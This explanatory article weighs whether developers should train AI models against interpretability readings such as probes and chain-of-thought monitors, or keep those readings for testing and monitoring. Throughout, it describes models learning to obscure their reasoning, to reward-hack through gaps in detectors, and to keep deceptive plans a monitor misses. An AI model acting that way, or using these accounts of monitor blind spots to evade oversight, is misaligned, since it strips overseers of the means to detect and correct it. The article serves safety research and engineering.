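OpenAI had suggested keeping reasoning readable by training only against monitors that see just the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that this training can still produce reasoning that obscures bad behaviour, for two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise to writing safe-looking reasoning. And because the reasoning comes before the answer, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so the training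 reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each.

Similarly, in experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, general deception probes on activations became unreliable during reinforcement learning, even though the training never used them. Leaving a reading out of training, as Mowshowitz's rule requires, therefore cannot guarantee that it stays an independent test, although training on it may still do more damage.

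The rule is also hard to follow strictly. If developers fix a faulty training environment because a monitor flagged it, they remove only the hacks the monitor can detect. The OpenAI researchers mention this possibility too, as Mowshowitz notes, but had found no evidence of it. Anyone who acts on a monitor's findings and then trains another model applies a little pressure toward hacks the monitor misses, so in practice developers are choosing how much of that pressure to apply.

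### Nanda's reply and the burden of proof

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered Goodfire's critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). Nanda argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. Developers consider training on behaviour acceptable and training on the chain of thought bad, and they mostly don't train on internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks the question should be settled by experiment.

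Internal readings might also let developers specify things that are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it detected that it was being watched. But critics most want to keep these same readings for testing. A developer who trains on a reading of whether the model registers that it is being tested can't then rely on that reading to check whether it does.

Nanda also questions whether the test is worth protecting yet. In February 2026, Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector, and said that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its pre-release reports was experimental and that no important conclusion depended on it. This argument will be weaker if the tools improve, as Nanda hopes they will.

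Interpretability includes many tools, and training that defeats one may not defeat the others. Nanda suggests that if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes, activation oracles (which describe activations in words), or probes for other concepts might still work, but accepts that all the tools could turn out to be fragile. The purpose of the training also matters. Nanda worries little about using internals to improve a model's coding style, but more about using them against reward hacking, because that might make deception in general harder to detect.

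A commenter replied that companies will not wait for the experiments. If a method seems to solve reward hacking, they will use it unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem, even without a detector they know is unaffected. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic had originally trained on the chain of thought, and that OpenAI had needed a whole paper to argue against this.

Nanda thought that outside researchers could easily check whether a method hides misbehaviour, but would also require them to show either that the method fails at its job or that the readings it damages are useful and important. The commenter instead wants the company to prove that the method is safe. They could agree about every experiment and still disagree about who has the burden of proof.

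Nanda also expected the difficulty of changing large training systems to delay any use in frontier models. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take at most a few days. If so, the delay would offer little protection. Someone else noted that developers have long trained on something similar. The reward model in ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning is often a language model with a linear layer on its final activations, which is essentially a probe. But that layer reads the reward model's activations rather than those of the model being trained, so it more closely resembles a probe on a frozen copy.

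### Some tools for training and others for testing

Tom McGrath's February essay for Goodfire proposed training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used during training run constantly, so they have to use little compute. For these, McGrath suggests sparse autoencoders and methods that split up a network's weights. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so the test can use slower tools, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate the model for a long time.

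This works only if the testing tools catch what the training tools miss. Imagine that a model could cheat in 100 ways, and that a probe used in training misses 10 of them. A separate test also misses 10. If training removes the 90 kinds of cheating that the probe catches, the relevant figure for the test is

P(test misses | probe misses).

If the tools' blind spots are unrelated, the test misses about 10% of the ten remaining kinds and catches nine. If the tools share eight blind spots, it misses 80% and catches only two. The test caught 90 of the original 100 in both cases, so its overall accuracy before training would not have revealed the difference. When the blind spots are shared, the test does worse because training has left mostly cases it handles badly, not because training has damaged it.

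Some evidence suggests that different tools have different blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and language-model classifier seemed to detect different things. But that experiment compared a probe with tools that read text, and it used harmful requests. Two tools that read activations may share more blind spots.

McGrath acknowledges this problem. The most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and a model might represent something in a way that none of them can recover. McGrath therefore has more hope for tools that can learn complicated patterns, such as activation oracles. Activation oracles still need much improvement, since they seldom led to the right quirk when Szablewski and colleagues had built it into a model's original preference training.

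Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. Developers may train on some measures, including internal ones, if they keep another measure for testing and don't train on it or on anything remotely similar. It is hard to decide what counts as similar. Two measures may get worse together when training optimises one of them, which developers can check by testing the other before and after training. The measures may also share blind spots from the start, which is harder to check because it requires examples that the measure used in training misses.

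Defenders of training on internals also set conditions for it, based on the experiments with rewards. Developers should not pass gradients through the detector, and should set the detector and KL penalties high enough to favour honest behaviour. They should also keep some probes out of training, preferably ones fitted to different data and layers. The method is also safer where honest behaviour is easy to find, as it was in the work on false claims.

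These conditions reduce the risk but do not remove it. Wong and colleagues saw their probe drift even though no gradient passed through it, perhaps because they ran it on the model being trained rather than on a frozen copy. The last condition also rules out many of the tasks on which models are most likely to cheat.

### A design that separates beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defends some training on internals in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026). He thinks the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought. But the human brain seems to do something similar. People can feel distress because they believe a friend far away is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to something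 inside its model of the world.

Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In a simplified version, the belief part of the system learns to predict the world, while the desire part scores each thought or plan and learns from reward. A detector reads the beliefs and changes the reward, which changes the desires. The reward does not directly change the beliefs, so it does not push them to become harder to read.

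Byrnes later added, as a correction, that the system may already contain a plan for deceiving people that the detector misses. If it happens to try that plan, it earns more reward than it would for a plan the detector catches, so it becomes more likely to deceive that way again. It might also reach such a plan gradually, if partial versions earn some reward. Wong and colleagues observed something like this in a language model, which first learned the hacks that their probe had missed from the start.

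Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than the same approach in a language model, where beliefs and desires aren't separated and a reward can change the weights behind both. A reader of the post suggested using gradient routing so that such rewards change only the weights responsible for desires. It is unclear whether a language model has separate weights for desires, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

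### Checking the assumptions

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on a measure can make it unreliable | Yes: after training with gradients through their monitors, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the monitors flagged nothing at their original thresholds |
| Internal readings can be the last check on a model that hides its faults | Not reliably yet: Cooney and colleagues' lie-detection probes did poorly on models trained to lie |
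| Damage to one reading spreads to others | Mostly not so far: new linear probes still detected harmfulness after Libon and colleagues' training, though Goodfire's toy network did become unreadable to linear probes |
| Readings stay accurate if developers leave them out of training | Not always: ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to spoil Taufeeque and colleagues' general deception probes |
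| Anyone who wants to train on a reading must first show that it is safe | No experiment can settle this |

The third row is the most encouraging for those who want to train on internals, but new probes are an easy test because researchers had labelled examples of harmful and harmless answers to fit them on. The critics mainly worry about a model with hidden goals, for which a developer might have no labelled examples. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether researchers can recover a known concept than about whether they could still discover an unknown one.

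It is reasonable to demand more evidence before training on readings of deception than before training on readings of factual accuracy. If training spoils a probe for false claims, a developer can still check the claims with a web search, but a developer who loses a deception probe may have no other way to notice deception.

### What companies say and sell

OpenAI's recommendation against strong pressure on the chain of thought applies to text, not activations. Anthropic reportedly had a similar policy, but *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes several failures to follow it. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it had not been a top priority. OpenAI seems to have kept its models' reasoning out of training. A rule against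 training on activations would need similar care, because a company could also break it by accident.

Anthropic plans to use interpretability as the test set, McGrath said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that also featured Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer. McGrath did not want to disrupt that plan and said that developers should not yet use Goodfire's methods to train a frontier model. McGrath said Goodfire would first need to run serious *auditing games*, in which investigators try to find a fault that someone has planted in a model. The investigators would have to do at least as well after training with Goodfire's methods as before it.

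Balsam advised against using the methods to make models less deceptive for now, and thought developers should perhaps never use them for some purposes. Goodfire was concentrating on problems such as false claims, where it could measure the results carefully and mistakes would do little harm. Its later experiments went beyond such problems to reward hacking and harmfulness, but they used open models and mainly checked whether probes still worked, which is a narrower test than an auditing game.

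In July 2026, Goodfire opened a private beta of Silico, a platform for training and debugging models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, and a shared workspace built for "frontier scale". The launch included a reproduction of Prasad and colleagues' work on false claims. Some people on social media then accused Goodfire of using the Most Forbidden Technique, although this was one of the safer uses by Balsam's standard.

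Goodfire sells both training methods and monitors that run while a model is in use. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that this gives the company a reason to be careful, because training that made models impossible to monitor would ruin its monitoring product. That incentive depends on someone noticing the damage. A monitor that has stopped working may raise fewer alarms, which a customer could mistake for an improvement in the model's behaviour.

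Goodfire also has a role in testing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the partners credible but said the arrangement fell short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give assessors the same access as employees. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI has rules for the assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods. But if it also adopted Goodfire's training methods, Goodfire would supply both the training tools and part of the test, and the two would be more likely to miss the same problems.

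## When is it better to shape, to monitor, or to do both?

Suppose a company finds that its résumé screener uses gender. A probe for gender would not help much, because it would flag every résumé that reveals the applicant's gender, and most do. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. The company has to change the screener, then test it by swapping the gender on résumés and comparing the scores. By contrast, a monitor can act directly on a request for help with a cyberattack, because the request itself is the problem.

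The choice therefore depends partly on the kind of fault. The rest depends mostly on when the company learns of the fault, who controls the model and what the company can afford.

### Before, during and after training

Developers have to decide on data filters, named units and most forms of gradient routing before the main training, which is usually too expensive to repeat. They can choose penalties, steering, inoculation prompts and detector rewards later, when they fine-tune the model. In an essay for Goodfire, McGrath expects most of the early benefit of intentional design to come during fine-tuning, because the model has already formed most of its concepts and the tools have more of them to act on. Developers can add a monitor at any time, even to a finished model.

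Fine-tuning can be too late to fix some faults. Bhalla and colleagues argue that preference training can hardly teach a model a trait it almost never showed beforehand without damaging its other abilities. If so, an unwanted trait that grows during preference training probably began earlier, as the fan fiction did, and cleaning only the preference data may leave its source in place.

The methods also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. Switching off a monitor leaves the model unchanged. Fel and colleagues trained only a small adapter in their harmfulness experiments, so removing it restores the original model. A data filter is easier to undo than to add later. A company that filtered out virology can still train the model on it afterwards, but a company that didn't filter would have to retrain from scratch to get the same protection, because methods that make a finished model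 forget have been easy to reverse. When it is unclear whether a subject is dangerous, a company that can accept a less knowledgeable model in the meantime therefore has reason to filter the subject out and keep the removed text.

### A concern that appears after release

Say a company learns that people are using its chatbot for a new kind of fraud. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can collect examples, fit a probe and start screening without changing the model. Saved conversations speed this up, because the company can run the old text through the model to get the activations. Removable modules and named units won't help unless the company chose a related subject in advance.

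The company can then fine-tune a new version that no longer helps with the fraud, but it will have to recheck its existing monitors. When Fel and colleagues trained a model through a harmfulness probe at layer 19, the original harmfulness probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. Moving the old monitor to another layer would often not have fixed this. McGrath considers such drift perhaps the hardest technical problem for intentional design.

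### Models with public weights

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the monitor, and the developer can't recall the file, so any protection has to be in the weights. Knowledge that the model never learned seems to be the hardest to restore. O'Brien and colleagues filtered risky biology out of their models' training data, and the models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on that material.

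Protection added in fine-tuning is less reliable, and how well it lasts depends on how the user modifies the model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues ran a standard tool for removing the refusal direction on their trained models. Harmfulness scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, whereas the same tool raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. Their models rarely refused anything, so there was little refusal to remove. However, fine-tuning one of them on 400 harmless conversations undid the protection almost completely. A developer who tested only the removal of the refusal direction would have thought the model much safer than it was.

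For a fault such as sycophancy, most users have no reason to undo the shaping, so accidental damage matters more than deliberate attacks. The developer can also publish a probe for users who want one, although it may become inaccurate once they fine-tune the model.

### Concepts that are also useful

When a model or its users need a concept, it is better to leave the concept in the model and limit how the model uses it. For example, an assistant needs its concept of harmfulness, and a vaccine researcher needs the virology that filtering the training data would remove. A reliance penalty can limit the concept's use in one decision, and a removable module can limit it for one group of users. A monitor is more flexible, since the company can set a looser threshold for verified researchers than for anonymous users of the same model.

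A penalty can also apply only under certain conditions, as in the experiment with golf balls and tees. A similar rule might let a language model use gender when translating into French but not when ranking job applicants. That would be a much harder test, because the model would have to identify which task it was doing in every conversation.

### Labels, computing and repeated runs

Shaping and monitoring both need labelled examples, but the number varies widely. Finding the background direction for the bird classifier took 64 birds, and training Libon and colleagues' harmfulness probes took 1,500 answers. Subtle and varied misbehaviour can require far more examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that detect sabotage and deception by AI agents. The probes' performance on SHADE-Arena, a separate test of sabotage, was still improving at 153,000 rows of training data.

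The value of a probe in training also depends on how many labels a company has. When Libon and colleagues trained Mistral with few examples, their probes gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability than preference training did. With 5,000 pairs of answers, the two methods were about equal.

A frozen copy adds computation because it reads every answer. As a rule of thumb, running text through a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and backpropagation takes four more. Writing an answer therefore takes about 2 operations and training on it takes about 6, for a total of 8. A frozen copy of the same size adds 2, or 25%. The added time is probably less than 25%, because a model can read a whole answer at once but has to write it token by token.

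The extra pass sometimes adds almost no compute, because a KL penalty already requires a reference model to process each answer. If that model is the frozen copy, the same pass can supply the activations. Prasad and colleagues could not rely on this for long, since they replaced their reference model with the current one every 192 steps. After training, however, their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's, so a company using the system would not need the compute to host a second model.

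Repeated runs can add more than either of these. Fel and colleagues tuned their frozen-copy reward on Mistral by trying strengths from 0.25 to 6, four numbers of answers per prompt and six ways of weighting later tokens, with one seed per setting. Seeds matter because a method can work in one run and fail in the next. If a method fails in one run out of five, a developer who tries three seeds has a 51% chance of seeing no failure (0.8³). With ten seeds, the chance falls to 11%.

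Monitoring needs less computing than shaping, but someone has to deal with the alarms. In the earlier example of a million responses, the monitor raised 10,940 alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a person about 365 hours. A second monitor that cut the alarms to 1,400 would reduce this to about 47 hours. The review work grows with the number of users, whereas a company pays for shaping once for each version of the model, so shaping becomes relatively cheaper as a model becomes more popular.

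### The price of a probe as a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad et al.) estimates how much its probes saved over 300 steps of training a model to make fewer false claims, compared with having Gemini 2.5 Pro check every reply with a web search.

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with web search | 32,768 replies per step × 300 steps × $35 per 1,000 searches | $344,064 |
| Probes | 12.43 hours × 128 processors × $2.40 per hour | $3,818 |

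The probes were about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini. The Gemini figure is deliberately low, because it counts only search fees, assumes one search per reply, and leaves out replies that the training procedure would have scored and then discarded. But Gemini might have been a more accurate judge and needed fewer steps. The probe figure covers only the time spent computing rewards, and excludes Gemini's labelling of the examples used to fit the probes and the checking of more than 500 examples by hand.

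Most of the saving comes from avoiding web searches, so it would be smaller for a judge that only has to read the text. Price also matters less if the probe performs worse, as in Wong and colleagues' biography experiment, where a language-model judge worked far better than the probe.

### How hard is it to add a probe to a large training system?

One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* questioned Nanda's doubts about changing large training systems, asking why a company couldn't simply run a probe on each answer and add the score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying" and described two ways to do it. The company could apply the probe while the model writes, which means changing the software that generates the answers. Or it could run the finished answers through the model again, which is easier to build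 but takes more computation.

Nanda still expected resistance, because a failed training run is very expensive and engineers are reluctant to add anything that might cause one. The commenter who expected the work to take a few days also thought the risk was very low, since a probe uses hardly any memory or compute. They disagreed more about refitting the probe during training, which Nanda thought would be very annoying because it puts an unusual operation in the middle of a run. The commenter thought it was not that bad.

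Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the optimists some support by showing that reading activations from a very large model is practical. The company modified an existing inference server, the software that runs a finished model, and collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. But the model's weights stayed fixed, so the project did not test the part Nanda considered hardest.

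### The methods side by side

| Method | What developers must know beforehand | When it applies | Main cost | Typical failure | Effect on later monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Which text teaches the fault | Before training on that text | Classifying the data; lost useful knowledge | The fault is spread over ordinary-looking examples | Broad concepts stay readable; finer ones less so |
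| Gradient routing | The subject or hack, with some labelled examples | Mostly before the main training; some versions later | Changes to the training system; some lost ability | Unlabelled cases differ too much from labelled ones | Little tested; a removable part left in place could serve as a monitor |
| Named units | A full list of concepts | Before the main training | Labelling the whole training set | A unit carries hidden information | The unit's direct effect on the output is readable |
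| Inoculation prompting or preventative steering | A description or direction for the trait | Fine-tuning | Finding a prompt or strength that works | The trait returns with certain prompts, or steering leaves much of it | Little tested; activations can help find the prompts |
| Reliance penalty | Examples that differ only in the concept | Fine-tuning | Extra backward pass; tuning | The model uses the concept along another direction | The original probe often works, but some forms erase the concept |
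| Detector as reward | Labelled examples, preferably from the same task | Reinforcement learning | Scoring every answer; repeated runs | The model learns hacks that the detector misses | Varies from slight loss to serious drift |
| Detector in the loss | Labelled examples | Fine-tuning | Refitting during training | The score falls but the behaviour stays | The original probe often fails; a refitted one usually works |
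| Monitoring alone | Labelled examples | Any time | Reviewing alarms, for as long as the model is in use | Unfamiliar cases; false alarms | No pressure to evade the monitor, but other training can cause drift |

A method that fails for one problem may work for another. Filtering did almost nothing against sycophancy in OLMo 3, while a reliance penalty worked well. For dangerous biology in a public model, filtering is better than the penalty, because a user could train a penalized model to use the knowledge again.

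### Combining shaping with monitoring

The example of a million responses, whose numbers are invented, also shows when it helps to both shape and monitor. Monitoring alone misses 50 of the 1,000 bad responses. Suppose shaping removes 90% of the bad responses, leaving 100. The monitor still wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Bad responses | True alarms | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
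| Monitoring alone | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 50 |
| Shaping alone | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| Both, monitor catches 80% | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 20 |
| Both, monitor catches half | 100 | 50 | 9,999 | 50 |
| Both, monitor catches none | 100 | 0 | 9,999 | 100 |

Doing both beats monitoring alone only if the monitor still catches more than half of what remains. In general, let c be the share of bad responses that the monitor catches before shaping, s the share that shaping removes, and c′ the share of the rest that the monitor catches afterwards. Doing both misses fewer if

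(1 − s)(1 − c′) < 1 − c.

If shaping removed half of the bad responses, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of the rest for doing both to miss fewer than monitoring alone. If shaping removed more than 95%, doing both would miss fewer even if the monitor caught none.

Shared blind spots can produce the tie at one half. If shaping removes only responses that the monitor would have caught, it removes 900 of those 950, leaving 50 that the monitor catches and 50 that it always missed. The result can be worse only if training also creates new misses.

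Even when shaping and monitoring work together, the alarms become less useful. Monitoring alone produces about 10 false alarms for each true one. Adding shaping raises that to 125, if the monitor catches 80% of the remaining faults. Reviewers who see so few real cases may start to dismiss the alarms. The company could raise the alarm threshold, or stop monitoring if the remaining faults are minor. If the faults are instructions for building a weapon, catching 80 more would probably be worth 10,000 false alarms.

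The company also has to find out which row of the table applies to it. If the monitor misses 20 bad responses, they are among about 990,000 that it did not flag, or about one in 50,000. Reading a random sample would almost never find one, so the company would have to estimate the catch rate with prompts designed to bring out the fault, and those may not resemble what its users ask.
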